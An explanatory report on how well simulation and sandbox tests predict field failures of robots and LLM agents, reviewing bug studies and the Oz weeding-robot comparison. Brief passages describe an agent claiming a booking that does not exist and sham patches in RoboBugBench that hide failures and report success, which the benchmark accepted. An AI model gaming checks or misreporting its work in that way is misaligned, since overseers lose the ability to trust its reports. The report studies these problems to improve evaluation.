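# How well simulation testing predicts field failures of robots and LLM-based agents

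## What does it mean for a simulation to predict a field failure?

Simulation testing means running a robot or software agent in an artificial environment to look for defects before it acts in the real one. Robot developers replace the machine's body and surroundings with a computer model. An LLM agent is a program in which a large language model acts over many steps through tools such as a web browser or a booking system. Its developers test it in a sandbox, an isolated environment where it can act without affecting real systems. A crash in simulation breaks nothing, and developers can set up rare or dangerous situations at will.

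The alternative is to test in the field, which here means real operation or a test with the real robot, real tools or real users. Field tests are slow. *The virtual lands of Oz* (Robert, Sotiropoulos and colleagues, 2020), a study of a weeding robot, reports that a half-day outing allowed only one or two hours of effective testing. The rest of the time went on loading the robot into a van, driving to the site and setting up.

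Simulation saves that effort but can be wrong in two ways. A robot can pass every simulated test and still fail on site, or it can fail in simulation for a reason that exists only in the simulator. Judging how far to trust simulated results requires counting both kinds of error.

### A simulated test, step by step

Developers usually test robots in software-in-the-loop simulation, running the robot's real control software against simulated sensors, actuators (such as wheel motors) and surroundings. *Before Autonomy Takes Control* (Chur, Santos de Moura and colleagues, 2026), a review of 247 papers on robot testing, uses the example of a restaurant robot. Suppose the robot has to carry an order from the kitchen to Table 3.

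1. The tester writes down a world and a mission: the floor plan, the tables and chairs, the starting point and the destination.
2. The simulator builds that world and computes what the robot's sensors would register in it, such as the distances that a laser scanner would return.
3. The control software receives these readings as if they came from real hardware. It estimates the robot's position, plans a path and sends speed commands to the wheels.
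4. The simulator works out where those commands would take the robot, moves the virtual robot there and computes new readings. Steps 3 and 4 repeat until the robot finishes, gives up or runs out of time.
5. The test platform saves a trace, a timed record of the commands, the robot's own estimate of its position and its true position in the virtual world.
6. A test oracle, the rule or program that decides whether the run passed or failed, checks the trace. For the restaurant robot it might require that the robot hit nothing, stayed below 0.8 metres per second, stopped within 0.3 metres of the table and signalled that it had finished.

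The control software is the only real component in this loop. The physics is modelled, often crudely. Low-fidelity simulation omits or simplifies much of it, such as friction, vibration or sensor noise, to run faster. The oracle is someone's attempt to specify correct behaviour, which is hard when a machine can do the same job acceptably in several ways. Even abandoning a mission can be acceptable. In the Oz study, the oracle accepted runs in which the robot reported an error and stopped safely. An oracle with too few checks will miss real failures even if the physics is accurate.

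An LLM agent's sandbox test follows the same loop. The real components are the language model and the program that connects it to its tools. The tester sets a task, such as booking a flight, and adds the necessary accounts and data to the sandbox. The model reads the request and issues a tool call, such as a search for flights. The sandbox replies using either a working copy of the tool or a tool emulator, a program (often another language model) that imitates the real tool's replies. The model reads the reply and issues another call, repeating this until it stops. A grader, the counterpart of the robot's test oracle, then scores the run. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, distinguishes the transcript, a complete record of the run, from the outcome, the state of the environment at the end. The distinction matters for scoring because an agent can report that it has booked the flight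 when the database contains no reservation.

### Faults, failures and issues

A failure is a single observed event in which the system under test does something it should not. A fault is a defect in the system that can cause failures. In a robot, a fault may be a bug or a bad algorithm. In an LLM agent, it may be a learned tendency that no one can locate in the code, such as reporting success without checking. A fault can exist for a long time without causing a failure, and one fault can cause many failures that look different.

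Testers see failures and have to infer the faults that caused them. Some studies therefore count issues, which are groups of failures that engineers trace to one underlying cause. If a fault in the restaurant robot's turning routine makes it clip a chair on Monday and enter the wrong aisle on Thursday, that counts as two failures and one issue.

The result can change greatly depending on whether we count failures or the distinct faults that cause them. In an invented example, a robot fails 50 times in the field, 40 times because of a fault in its turning routine and 10 times because of nine other faults. A simulation that reveals only the turning fault has found the cause of 80% of the failures but only 10% of the faults. The first figure is useful to an operator who wants fewer collisions next month, but it would not reassure a safety engineer if one of the nine missed faults could injure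 somebody.

### The four outcomes of a paired test

A paired test runs the same version of the system on the same case twice, once in simulation and once in the field, and has four possible results.

| | Fails in the field | Passes in the field |
|---|---|---|
| **Fails in simulation** | Fails in both: the simulation gave a correct warning | Spurious failure, if the simulator or the test caused it |
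| **Passes in simulation** | False clearance | Passes in both |

A false clearance is a pass in simulation for a case that fails in the field. A spurious failure is a failure in simulation that the simulator or the test itself causes and that would not occur in the field. The table includes an "if" because one good run in the field does not prove that a simulated failure was spurious. The same case can fail on one attempt and pass on the next, in simulation or in the field, so someone has to find out why the simulated run failed.

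Two measures follow from the table. The catch rate, a form of recall (or sensitivity), is the share of faults found in the field that simulation also reveals. The spurious share, a false discovery rate, is the share of failures or issues reported in simulation that are spurious.

Both measures leave out cases that pass in both simulation and the field, because counting them can make a simulator look accurate even when it misses every failure. If 5 of 100 deliveries fail in the field and all 100 succeed in simulation, the results agree in 95% of cases, although the simulation predicted none of the five failures.

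This example, again with invented counts, applies the two measures to issues. Field tests of a robot reveal 10 issues. Simulation of the same software reveals 9, and 6 of them match issues from the field. The catch rate is 6/10, or 60%, and the other 4 field issues did not appear in simulation.

That leaves 3 issues that only the simulation reported. Some of them may be real defects that the field tests missed, so the spurious share could be lower than 3/9, or 33%. Suppose the engineers investigate and find that 2 of the 3 are products of the simulator, while the third is a real defect that no field test triggered. The spurious share by issue is then 2/9, or about 22%. The spurious share by failure could be far higher. If the 9 issues produced 200 failing runs, and 120 of those were spurious, mostly because of a badly modelled brake, the share would be 60%.

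None of this arithmetic can be done from simulation results alone. A developer who has only those results can see the 9 reported issues and, with enough work, sort the real from the spurious, but cannot learn that 4 others exist. The field results must also come from the same version of the system, since a new version may have different faults. Even then, the catch rate covers only the faults that the field tests uncovered. A short field campaign finds the common faults first, and if those are also the easy ones to simulate, the catch rate will overstate the share of all faults that the simulator catches.

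### Reproduced, revealed, forecast

Published studies make three different claims about simulation, and it is easy to take one for another.

One claim is that simulation could reproduce a known fault. Researchers go through a project's history of bug fixes and ask, for each bug, whether a simulator could have triggered it. Sotiropoulos, Guiochet and colleagues did this for an experimental all-terrain robot in *Can Robot Navigation Bugs be Found in Simulation?* (2017), and Timperley, Afzal and colleagues did it for an open-source autopilot in *Crashing simulated planes is cheap* (2018). The claim can be stronger or weaker, and the form that Sotiropoulos and colleagues filled in for each bug had separate entries for "reproduced" and "reproducible in theory". Either way, the investigator already knows the bug and can arrange the conditions that expose it. A tester who does not know about the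 bug has to find those conditions and needs an oracle that will flag the result. The share of reproducible bugs is therefore closer to an upper limit on the share that testing would catch than to an estimate of it, and it does not measure how often simulation produces spurious failures.

A stronger claim is that simulation did reveal a fault. Here the testers design their tests without knowing what is wrong with the system, then compare their results with those from the field. Only this kind of study can yield a catch rate. Robert and colleagues, for example, kept the field results from the simulation team until the final comparison.

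The third claim is a forecast of a failure rate, such as 2% of deliveries going wrong. It requires simulated cases to occur in roughly the same proportions as in the field, but most test suites are designed to favor difficult cases. In *Bridging Research and Practice in Simulation-based Testing of Industrial Robot Navigation Systems*, Khatiri, Viña Barrientos and colleagues (2025) tested ANYmal, a four-legged inspection robot made by the Swiss company ANYbotics. They used a search program that rearranged obstacles to bring the robot as close to them as possible. One experimental navigation algorithm completed 40.3% of the 429 resulting tests, and a newer one completed 71.2% of the same tests. Neither percentage is a forecast of performance in a factory, because the obstacle layouts were chosen to be difficult.

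The comparison between the two algorithms is better evidence, although the search had targeted the older one's weaknesses. When the researchers generated new tests against the newer algorithm, it still completed 68.3% of them. But they ranked the algorithms only in simulation and did not publish matching field results for either.

A simulation can forecast the number of field failures correctly and still have a poor catch rate. If 10 of 100 deliveries fail in simulation and 10 of the same 100 fail in the field, the forecast is perfect even if no delivery failed in both. That forecast might satisfy an insurer, but it would not help an engineer who has to repair the robot.

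### What roboticists believe

Many roboticists think simulation is too far from reality to stand in for field tests. The most direct evidence comes from Afzal, Katz and colleagues (2020), in *A Study on the Challenges of Using Robotics Simulators for Testing*, who surveyed robotics developers in November 2019 through online forums, social media and university mailing lists. All 82 people who completed the survey had used a simulator, and almost 85% had used one for testing. Yet 28 of them had at some point decided against simulation for a project, and 15 of those 28 said that it was not realistic or accurate enough. The same number blamed a lack of time or resources. (Respondents could give more than one reason.)

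One developer complained that their model had no tyres, so it behaved wrongly in corners and under hard acceleration at higher speeds. Another found the discrepancy between simulated and real physical interactions too big for simulation to be worthwhile. A third was less concerned about the differences, saying that "not everything can be tested, but a lot can be." Of the 69 respondents asked about automated testing, 27 had never tried to use simulation for it, and distrust of simulation was one of their reasons. The sample leans towards simulator users and people who have worked in academia (79%), so the percentages may not hold for the industry as a whole. *Robotics Software Engineering* (García, Strüber and colleagues, 2020) reports similar views from practitioners in service robotics, who stressed real-world testing because simulations are inaccurate.

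Experts repeated the view at a workshop in Detroit in October 2023, attended by 53 people, 72% of them academic researchers and 23% from industry. The workshop's report, *Software Engineering for Robotics* (Le Goues, Elbaum and colleagues, 2024), calls the difference between the real and the simulated world the "simulation reality gap". The gap explains, at least in part, why faults still turn up in the field after extensive simulation and why field testing remains the gold standard. This means only that the catch rate is below 100%, which few would dispute. The report also states that faults found in simulation are unlikely to occur in the field, which would mean that the spurious share is high, but it gives no count to support this.

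Khatiri and colleagues asked eight ANYbotics engineers how much the gap between simulation and reality worried them in the navigation tests described above. Half were marginally concerned and half were not concerned, though some still wanted a check on the real robot. Their reservations included sensor noise, moving objects and the use of simple boxes and cylinders as obstacles. These answers are weak evidence about robotics in general, because all eight engineers worked at one company and five knew the tool only from presentations and discussions. One engineer said of Surrealist, the search program, "I never saw a failure case that we did not yet see with Surrealist". Taken literally, that is a catch rate of 100%. This seems to conflict with the same paper's report that field tests of the company's current release found two new types of failure, after which the team asked for simulated tests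 aimed at them. Outsiders cannot calculate the actual catch rate because ANYbotics keeps the detailed results confidential.

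## How many known robot bugs could low-fidelity simulation reproduce?

The two studies of past bug fixes challenge the roboticists' distrust of simulation, since both concluded that a simple simulator could have triggered the great majority of the bugs. However, their counts combine bugs tested in a simulator with bugs assessed only by reading the code.

### 33 bugs in a research robot

Sotiropoulos, Guiochet and colleagues studied the navigation software of Mana, an experimental all-terrain robot, and found 33 bugs by examining 356 commits to its source code. They reproduced 11 of the bugs in simulation and judged that low-fidelity simulation could reproduce another 21, but did not run those. They judged that the one remaining bug needed high-fidelity simulation because it depended on the robot's vibration while turning on the spot, which simplified physics leaves out.

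The researchers reproduced 11 of the 33 bugs (33%) in a simulator. They judged that low-fidelity simulation could reproduce another 21, which would bring the total to 32 (97%), but nobody tried. This is probably because running an old bug takes much more work than judging one. A researcher has to rebuild the software as it stood before the fix, connect it to a simulator and construct a situation that triggers the bug.

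The 97% figure is mostly expert opinion about one academic robot, though an expert who has read the fix knows the cause of the bug and can usually tell whether it involves physics. With only 33 bugs, the true share could be anywhere from about 84% to nearly 100%, even if the bugs were a random sample and every judgement were right.

### 228 bugs in an autopilot

Timperley and colleagues did a larger study of ArduPilot, an open-source autopilot that runs on more than a million drones, planes, rovers and other vehicles. The project had 29,081 commits by October 2017. They used a script to narrow these to 333 likely bug fixes, mainly by searching for the words "bug" and "fix" and keeping only changes to the code that controls a particular type of vehicle. Two researchers then read all 333 candidates, and a third person settled their disagreements, leaving 228 bugs.

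The researchers had expected most of these bugs to be impractical to reproduce in simulation. They were surprised by how few had demanding requirements.

| What the bug needs in order to appear | Bugs (of 228) | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Physical hardware | 10 | 4% |
| Events that happen at the same time | 13 | 6% |
| Environmental conditions | 22 | 10% |
| A particular configuration | 81 | 36% |

Of the 10 hardware bugs, five were in code for one platform, four affected lights and sounds, and one appeared only on a device with little memory. The environmental bugs included one that needed wind and two that needed a person to throw a plane into the air.

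Timperley and colleagues do not say how many bugs need no hardware, no simultaneous events and no environmental conditions, but their counts set limits. If no bug has more than one of these requirements, then 10 + 13 + 22 = 45 bugs have one, and 228 − 45 = 183 have none. If some bugs have several requirements, fewer than 45 bugs are affected and more than 183 remain. The most that could remain is 206, because 22 bugs need environmental conditions. Between 80% and 90% of the bugs therefore need none of the three. (The paper also gives 183 as the number of bugs that developers fixed by changing a single file, which is a coincidence.)

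A simple simulator can reproduce a bug that needs a particular configuration only if the tester chooses the right settings. ArduPilot has many settings, some fixed when the software is compiled and others adjustable while it runs. In the worst case, all 81 configuration bugs are among the 183 that a simple simulator could reproduce, and only 102 bugs (45%) would appear whatever the settings.

These labels are also largely judgements, because the researchers read the description and code of each fix but ran the faulty version only in some cases. The two who did the labelling disagreed on more than 150 of about 1,600 labels, and a third person decided those. The researchers published the faulty software for every bug that did not require special hardware, so that others could check their work.

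### A bug that takes four commands

To show that simulation could reveal such bugs, Timperley and colleagues built a test tool called Houston. For each command, the tester specifies the state the vehicle should reach and a time limit. Houston sends the command to a simulated vehicle and repeatedly checks the vehicle's state. The test fails if the vehicle does not reach the expected state in time.

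One of the bugs concerned arming, the step that enables a drone's motors. After receiving an arm command while it was already armed, the drone could not arm again later. Houston reveals the bug with four commands:

1. Arm. The drone arms, as expected.
2. Arm again. The drone is still armed, so the test continues, but the command has triggered the bug.
3. Disarm. The drone disarms, as expected.
4. Arm. The drone stays disarmed, time runs out and Houston reports a failure.

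The drone never leaves the ground, so the quality of the simulated physics makes no difference. The paper's other two examples are similar. In one, a parachute command starts an unwanted motor test and arms the drone without permission. In the other, the drone fails to arm in one of its flight modes. These are mistakes in the control software's logic, which even a crude simulator runs in full.

The researchers knew each of the three bugs from its fix and wrote a sequence of commands to expose it, so Houston did not discover any of them. A tester without that knowledge would have had to think of, for example, arming the drone twice.

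### Reproducible does not mean found

The ExoMars lander illustrates the difference. It crashed on Mars in October 2016, at a cost of about $350 million. Timperley and colleagues recount that investigators reproduced the failure by recreating its circumstances in simulation, but only after the real crash.

The ArduPilot counts suggest that a tester who does not already know the bug will often find the failure harder to recognise than to trigger. Only 6 of the 228 bugs were likely to crash the software, and crashes are easy to detect automatically. Another 17 affected only logs or status messages. The remaining 205 changed the vehicle's behaviour, so the test oracle has to specify what the vehicle should have done. At the time of the study, ArduPilot's developers already tested every commit in simulation, but their tests started from fixed coordinates and followed a set list of commands. Such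 tests cover few of the configurations on which 81 of the bugs depended.

The sample may also make simulation look more effective than it is. A history of fixes contains only the bugs that developers managed to fix, and bugs that appear under simple conditions are easier to report, diagnose and repair. A bug that appears only rarely, such as in a gust of wind, may never be fixed. Timperley and colleagues acknowledge this and give two replies.

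One argument is that ArduPilot's continued popularity suggests its developers have fixed the bugs that most interfered with its use. This is reasonable for common bugs, but popularity is weak evidence that they have fixed rare and dangerous ones.

Studies of other kinds of software also found this pattern. Grottke and colleagues (2010) examined 520 faults in the onboard software of 14 NASA space missions and found that 61.4% did not depend on complex conditions such as timing or interaction with the environment, which is a majority but well below 80%. Cotroneo and colleagues (2013), who studied software outside robotics, found that the share of simple bugs stayed constant over time and that simple bugs were as severe as complex ones. If robots are similar, the bugs that simulation reproduces easily are worth finding, even if it misses others.

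Another problem is that Timperley and colleagues could not tell whether many of the 228 bugs were found in the field or in simulation. A bug first seen in a simulator is reproducible there by definition, so including it raises the reproducible share. But a bug that a developer catches in simulation before committing the code leaves no fix in the history, and its absence can lower the share. Without knowing where the bugs were found, nobody can turn the 80% into a catch rate.

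### Bugs in the handling of sensors

The ArduPilot sample covered only the code for particular types of vehicle. It left out the libraries that all the vehicles share, which contain much of the code for reading sensors. Two later studies led by Max Taylor focus on sensors, and their results are less favourable to simulation.

*A Study on Software Bugs in Unmanned Aircraft Systems* (Taylor, Boubin and colleagues, 2021) examined 277 bugs from 2016 to 2020 in ArduPilot and PX4, another open-source autopilot. It classed 63 as sensor bugs, in which the software misused a sensor or its readings. Sensor bugs made up 23 of the 59 bugs that led to a crash or to the pilot losing control.

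Some sensor bugs are easy to simulate. Of the 63 bugs, 25 appear when a sensor fails, and only 6 of those need specific hardware to reproduce. In one example, a flying drone's GPS fails and reports a speed of zero. The software treats this as a stall and turns off the motors, so the drone crashes. A tester can reproduce this by switching off the simulated GPS in mid-flight.

Bugs in drivers, the software that communicates with individual devices, are much harder to reproduce in simulation. Another 23 sensor bugs appear in normal use, sometimes as soon as the drone is switched on, and 17 of them need specific hardware because they are in drivers. No simulator covers every device in use, so developers cannot catch such bugs until they test on the real device. Including these 17, at least 23 of the 63 sensor bugs (37%) need specific hardware, compared with 4% of the bugs in the earlier ArduPilot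 sample. This share depends heavily on which part of the software researchers examine.

The study does not give a reliable figure for all 277 bugs. In its results section, 74% are reproducible under default settings, 20% under modified settings and 6% only with specific hardware or special timing. But 6% of 277 is about 17 bugs, fewer than the 23 hardware-dependent sensor bugs alone. The conclusion gives the share of bugs that simulation can reproduce as 43%, with no explanation for the difference. Several other percentages in the conclusion also differ from those in the results section, so the 43% may be left over from an earlier count.

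The researchers put five known sensor bugs back into the software and exposed all five in simulation by disabling the sensors listed in the original bug reports. In *Avis*, Taylor, Chen and colleagues (2021) ran a more informative test of whether a search could find such bugs without those instructions.

Avis is a program that makes simulated sensors fail at chosen moments during a flight. A drone reads its sensors thousands of times a second, so no tester can try a failure at every moment. Avis focuses on the moments when the drone changes mode, such as from takeoff to cruising, because code that handles a sensor failure often works in one mode but not in the next. Taylor and colleagues put five serious known bugs back into the autopilots and compared Avis with three other search methods. Avis found all five. An improved version of a method designed for self-driving cars found two, and the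 original version and a random search found none.

Testing with the same simulator and the same five reproducible bugs found anywhere from 0% to 100% of them, depending on how the tester searched. The five bugs were also a favourable selection, because the researchers left out bugs that needed special conditions such as heavy wind. In their wider sample of 44 sensor bugs, only 47% were reproducible under default settings.

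A previously unknown bug shows why the search method matters. If a drone's motion sensors failed during the last two metres of a landing, the software tried to fly home using GPS, which is too imprecise at that height, and the drone crashed. The landing took less than 4 seconds of an 80-second flight. Avis found the bug in an hour, while the researchers estimated that a random search would need nearly 10 hours for a 98% chance of triggering the crash.

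Avis found 10 previously unknown bugs, and developers had reproduced two of them by publication. The paper reports no false positives. But it describes no real flights, so it does not establish how often a failure reported by Avis would also occur in the air.

### Later work that relies on simulation

Researchers still use the Mana study to justify testing in simulation alone. *RoboBugBench* (Tuzikov, 2026) measured how well language models repair robot software, using 33 real bugs in Nav2, an open-source navigation package. The model receives the faulty code and a short description of the failure, and returns a patch. The benchmark compiles the patched software and runs a simulated robot through its missions three times. Three Claude models each repaired 8 to 12 of the 33 bugs.

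Tuzikov cites the Mana study to support grading only in simulation, saying that low-fidelity simulation can reveal most real navigation bugs. He adds that nobody has measured whether the benchmark's verdicts hold on hardware. "Reveal" is too strong a word for the Mana evidence, which consists of 11 reproduced bugs and 21 judgements. In the Mana study, Sotiropoulos and colleagues asked whether a faulty robot would fail in simulation. Grading repairs also requires evidence that robots that pass in simulation rarely fail in reality, which the study did not examine.

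RoboBugBench also can't be used to check the Mana result. Tuzikov included a bug only if the faulty and repaired software behaved differently in simulation, which guarantees that every bug in the set can be reproduced there.

Some passes were wrong even within the simulator. Tuzikov wrote sham patches for 11 of the bugs, each of which hid the failure without repairing the fault, and the benchmark accepted all 11. One bug caused a division by zero when a user set a certain parameter to zero. The sham patch accepted new values, reported success and stored them where no other code read them. The robot stopped crashing and drove normally, but the setting no longer worked. A statistical comparison of the same runs rejected 4 of the 11 sham patches and none of 5 correct ones. The benchmark would have to record more of the software's internal state to catch the shams that are hardest to detect.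 More realistic physics would not expose a broken setting that has no visible effect on how the robot drives.

The verdicts also varied between attempts. On an early set of 15 bugs, Tuzikov had the same model attempt each repair twice, and the verdict changed for 6 of them. The model wrote a new patch each time, in a different format, so this figure does not measure how often the simulator would change its verdict on the same patch. Random variation between runs can still cause a correct patch to be rejected, because a patch must pass all three runs. A correct patch that passes 90% of individual runs has only a 0.9³ = 73% chance of acceptance.

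Dan (2026), in *ROBODX*, also tested repairs in simulation, but added the faults to working navigation software himself, so he knew exactly how many there were. In one example, he weakened the robot's steering back to its route and removed a limit on its speed command. The weak steering alone made the robot fail 6 of 21 test missions. The missing limit alone caused no failures, but the two faults together caused 16. Claude Opus 5.5 repaired the steering but did not restore the limit, and the robot passed every mission.

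On 50 tasks with two faults each, Opus produced 49 repairs that passed every check, but only 17 of them removed both faults. Each fault it left behind caused failures in the test missions only when the other fault was also present. The proportion does not carry over to ordinary robot software, because Dan selected pairs of faults that mostly caused failures in combination. The instructions also asked for minimal fixes, and 18 of the 32 remaining faults were numerical settings whose correct values were not in the documentation.

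The experiment adds a case in which simulation misses faults even though there is no gap between simulation and reality. The only robot is the simulated one, and the missing speed limit still goes unnoticed until something else goes wrong. Dan also tested the models on 97 real bug fixes from ArduPilot, Nav2 and a related package, but graded those repairs with the projects' own software tests. Neither his work nor RoboBugBench compared simulation results with the behaviour of a physical robot.

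## What happened when the same robot software was tested in simulation and in the field?

Robert and colleagues studied a robot whose faults nobody knew yet, whereas the Mana and ArduPilot studies examined past fixes. The robot was Oz, a weeding machine made by Naïo Technologies, a small French company. Naïo tested a new version of Oz's software in real fields while researchers at LAAS-CNRS, a laboratory in Toulouse, tested it in simulation. The two groups then compared the issues they had found.

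### The robot and its simulator

The Oz robot weighs 120 kg with its tools and drives between rows of vegetables at 0.4 metres per second. It follows the rows with a laser scanner. At the end of a row it makes a U-turn into the next gap, using two cameras to find the red stakes that mark where each row starts and ends. It also has to decide whether a gap is wide enough to need two passes. It is too slow to be very dangerous, but it could crush crops or drive out of the field onto a road if it took a bad path.

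Naïo had built a software-in-the-loop simulator on Gazebo, a platform that many robotics researchers use. Its engineers first modelled the contact between wheels and ground in detail to reproduce mud, stones and sliding. That model was too slow for a workstation with two four-core processors and 64 GB of memory, even on a small, flat field with three rows. The engineers switched to a much simpler model, in which the wheels are plain cylinders and there is no friction with the ground. According to Waeselynck in *Les mondes virtuels*, the simulator also leaves out the weeding itself and the braking effect of the motors, and its camera images have no visual artefacts.

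After this experience, Naïo's engineers thought the simulator was too unrealistic for serious testing. They used it only for a smoke test, a quick check that the software can complete a mission before anyone loads the robot into a van. The software in the study passed this test, which usually consisted of one run in a virtual field that a tester judged by eye.

### Random fields and an automatic oracle

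The LAAS researchers replaced the single field with a program that generates fields at random. It works in three steps:

1. The program draws a value for each of 15 parameters, such as the number of rows, the type of vegetable and the roughness of the ground. Some combinations are not allowed. Neighbouring rows, for example, must have nearly the same length.
2. It builds a field from those values. A noise function shapes the ground, and the program shifts each plant slightly out of line and leaves some plants out.
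3. It writes the field and the robot's mission to files that the simulator can load.

In *Testing an agriculture robot in virtual crop fields* (Waeselynck, Robert and colleagues, 2019), each field had one to three rows, each 5 to 15 metres long, with gaps of 0.65 to 1.65 metres between them. Each plant had at most a 5% chance of being missing. The researchers wanted the fields to represent reasonable working conditions, since Naïo would learn little from a failure in an absurd field. Their first design had more than 30 parameters and allowed stakes to be missing or misplaced, but they removed the missing and misplaced stakes because Naïo's engineers thought them too hard on the robot.

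The oracle was also hard to design because Naïo had no written list of what Oz should and should not do. The researchers and engineers agreed on eight checks, but only five counted towards the verdict in the main tests.

| Check | Used for the verdict? | Runs that failed it (of 400) |
|---|---|---|
| Completes each U-turn in 5 to 7 manoeuvres | Yes | 0 |
| Weeds the rows in the right order | Yes | 70 |
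| Hits no vegetables or stakes | Yes | 142 |
| Stays inside the field | Yes | 57 |
| Stops promptly after reporting an error | Yes | 14 |
| Keeps a set distance from the vegetables | No, Naïo saw this as a matter of performance | – |
| Knows its own position accurately | No, for the same reason | – |
| Stays below the maximum speed | No, disabled after trial runs | – |

The researchers disabled the speed check because the simulated Oz robot kept exceeding the limit downhill in trial runs. They traced this to the lack of motor braking in the simulation. A real Oz would not speed up in that way.

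Neither LAAS nor Naïo knew of the issues when they designed the fields and the checks, so they could not have tailored the tests to find them. The LAAS researchers did not see the source code, and they did not see the field results until the final comparison.

### 400 simulated missions

The researchers generated 80 fields and ran the robot five times in each. A run took about three and a half minutes, so all 400 took about 24 hours. The robot failed in 192 runs (48%), and the most common failure was a collision.

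The result often changed when the researchers repeated the same mission in the same field. The robot passed all five runs in 32 fields, failed all five in 25, and had mixed results in the other 23 (29%). Small timing variations in both the control software and the simulator can send the robot down a different path. A single run per field would have revealed failures in about 38 fields on average (192 failed runs divided by five), whereas five runs revealed failures in 48. *Testing a non-deterministic robot in simulation* examines how many repeats such a robot needs.

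The researchers went through all 192 failing runs and sorted them into four suspected issues:

- Trouble with U-turns, which played a part in 75% of the failing runs. The robot often finished a turn badly placed, then entered the wrong row or drove into the crops.
- Late stops after an error. The robot stopped correctly 75 times and late in 14 runs, which looked like a timing fault in its software.
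- Drifting into the crops while following a row, perhaps because the robot had lost sight of the plants.
- Driving on past the end of a row, which happened in two runs.

### Why the smoke test had missed the main fault

The smoke test included two U-turns, so it ran the faulty part of the software. But its simulated field was flat, with few weeds, and always had the same layout. The random fields had uneven ground, irregular rows and many different missions. Robert and colleagues credit this variety as a whole with exposing the fault and do not say which feature made the U-turns fail.

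Using the same field every time also made the smoke test less informative. The test could reject broken versions of the software, but every version that reached field testing had already passed it, so it revealed nothing about the faults that remained in those versions.

The published counts show that Naïo would have needed to simulate only a few different fields to have a good chance of seeing a U-turn failure. If 75% of the 192 failing runs involved a U-turn, that is 144 of 400 runs, or 36%. A tester who ran the robot once in each of five random fields would have had a 1 − 0.64⁵ = 89% chance of seeing a U-turn failure, in about 18 minutes of simulation. The robot passed all five runs in 40% of the random fields, so a tester who did all five runs in one random field would have had a 40% chance of seeing no failure of any kind, compared with 0.52⁵, or about 4%, for one run in each of five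 fields.

Naïo's engineers could therefore have found their worst problem before the first field trip, using the simulator they distrusted. In this case, running only one test was a bigger obstacle than the simulator's lack of realism, which they had blamed.

### The field results

In notes that Naïo shared from five half-day field sessions, operators recorded 23 navigation failures. Trouble with U-turns caused 15 of them, including 11 in which the robot came out of the turn on a bad path into the next row. The operators judged the robot by eye and stopped it when they saw a collision coming.

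The comparison began about four months after the last session, when Naïo had already diagnosed most of the failures. Clément Robert spent a week at the company, where he read the operators' notes, spoke to the developers and replayed examples of simulated failures with them. The final list has nine issues.

| Issue | Found in the field? | Found in simulation? | Cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| I1: Bad U-turns | Yes, 15 failures | Yes | Real. The U-turn method was inadequate, and engineers could not find a single fault |
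| I2: U-turns take too much space | No | Yes | Real. The planned manoeuvres left too little margin at the edge of the field |
| I3: Wrong direction after losing sight of a row | Yes, 4 failures | Yes | Real. The robot guesses the direction from its recent path, and the guess can be wrong |
| I4: Seeing one stake as two | Yes, 2 failures | No | Real. Artefacts in camera images confused the stake detector |
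| I5: Poor alignment at the start of a row | Yes, 1 failure | Only with a later check | Real. The robot took too long to line up with the plants |
| I6: Stopping outside the field | Yes, 1 failure | No | Real. The robot skidded and misjudged how far it had travelled |
| I7: Missing the end of a row | Not in these sessions | Yes, 2 runs | Undiagnosed. Naïo later saw rare cases in the field |
| I8: Stopping late after an error | No | Yes, 14 runs | Spurious. The simulation scripts contained a bug |
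| I9: Speeding downhill | No | Yes, in trial runs | Spurious. The simulator left out motor braking |

U-turn failures were the worst issue in both simulation and field testing. They were so persistent that Naïo gave up on repairs and rewrote the whole function. Simulation also showed effects that the operators had not seen in five sessions, such as the robot returning to a row it had already weeded. This variety helps engineers when the fault is a bad algorithm, because they have to judge a replacement by all the ways the old one failed.

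The other four field issues each exposed a different weakness in the simulated tests.

In two of the four field failures for I3, the robot lost the row at a gap where many consecutive plants had not grown. The generated fields had gaps of only two or three plants. Each plant had at most a 5% chance of being missing, so the chance of three missing in a row at a given spot was at most 1 in 8,000, and a gap of ten would practically never occur. I3 still appeared in simulation because the virtual ground was rougher than a real field, which made the laser scanner tilt up and down and keep losing the plants.

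I4 did not appear in simulation because the stakes in the simulated camera images stood out sharply against plain ground and sky, so the robot never detected one stake as two. The researchers manually checked every run in which the robot had reported an unexpected number of stakes, and found that it had counted correctly but entered the wrong row. They suggest adding visual disturbances to the simulated images, which would not require better physics.

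I5 was a problem with the oracle. The simulated robot did start some rows badly, but no active check covered its distance from the plants. After learning about the field failure, the researchers rewrote an unused distance check to look for large or rapidly changing distances. The new check detected the field problem and others like it. In one case, the robot weeded the wrong side of a row for 3 metres before correcting itself.

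Only I6 needed the wheel physics that Naïo had removed. A robot cannot skid realistically in a simulator without friction.

### The catch rate and the spurious share

The ratios that follow are arithmetic on the paper's list of issues, not figures that Robert and colleagues published.

The five field sessions revealed five diagnosed issues: I1, I3, I4, I5 and I6. Simulation with the original oracle revealed two of them, I1 and I3, a catch rate of 40%. With the later check, it also revealed I5, which raises the catch rate to 60%.

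Only the 40% describes the blind test, because the researchers wrote the check that exposed I5 after they knew what to look for, as in the studies of past bugs. The 60% is the share of field issues that occurred in the simulator, whether or not the oracle noticed them, and a fair guide to how the improved test would do if I5 came back in a later version. The abstract of the Oz paper states that the virtual tests revealed "most software issues found in the field", which is true only if the later check is counted.

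Simulation does much better when the issues are weighted by the number of field failures they caused. Waeselynck and colleagues calculate that the issues found in simulation caused 20 of the 23 field failures (87%). With the original oracle, the figure would be 19 (83%). The U-turn issue alone caused 15 failures. The missed issues could still be serious. In I6, for example, the robot stopped more than 1.5 metres beyond the stakes, and the researchers counted leaving the field among the most critical failures.

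Six diagnosed issues appeared in simulation (I1, I2, I3, I5, I8 and I9), and two of them, I8 and I9, were spurious (33%). This percentage depends on three choices: whether to count the speed check that the researchers disabled, whether to count the later distance check, and how to treat I7, whose cause nobody had found.

| Checks included | I7 left out | I7 real | I7 spurious |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed check and later distance check | 2/6 (33%) | 2/7 (29%) | 3/7 (43%) |
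| Speed check only | 2/5 (40%) | 2/6 (33%) | 3/6 (50%) |
| Later distance check only | 1/5 (20%) | 1/6 (17%) | 2/6 (33%) |
| Neither | 1/4 (25%) | 1/5 (20%) | 2/5 (40%) |

The share ranges from 17% to 50%, even though the robot's behavior did not change. The second row is closest to the researchers' original test, which included the speed check but not the distance check added later. I7 is more likely to be real than spurious, because Naïo later saw robots miss the end of a crop row in the field, though the cause there may be different. If the cause is the same and the later sightings count as field results, the catch rate rises to 4/6, or 67%.

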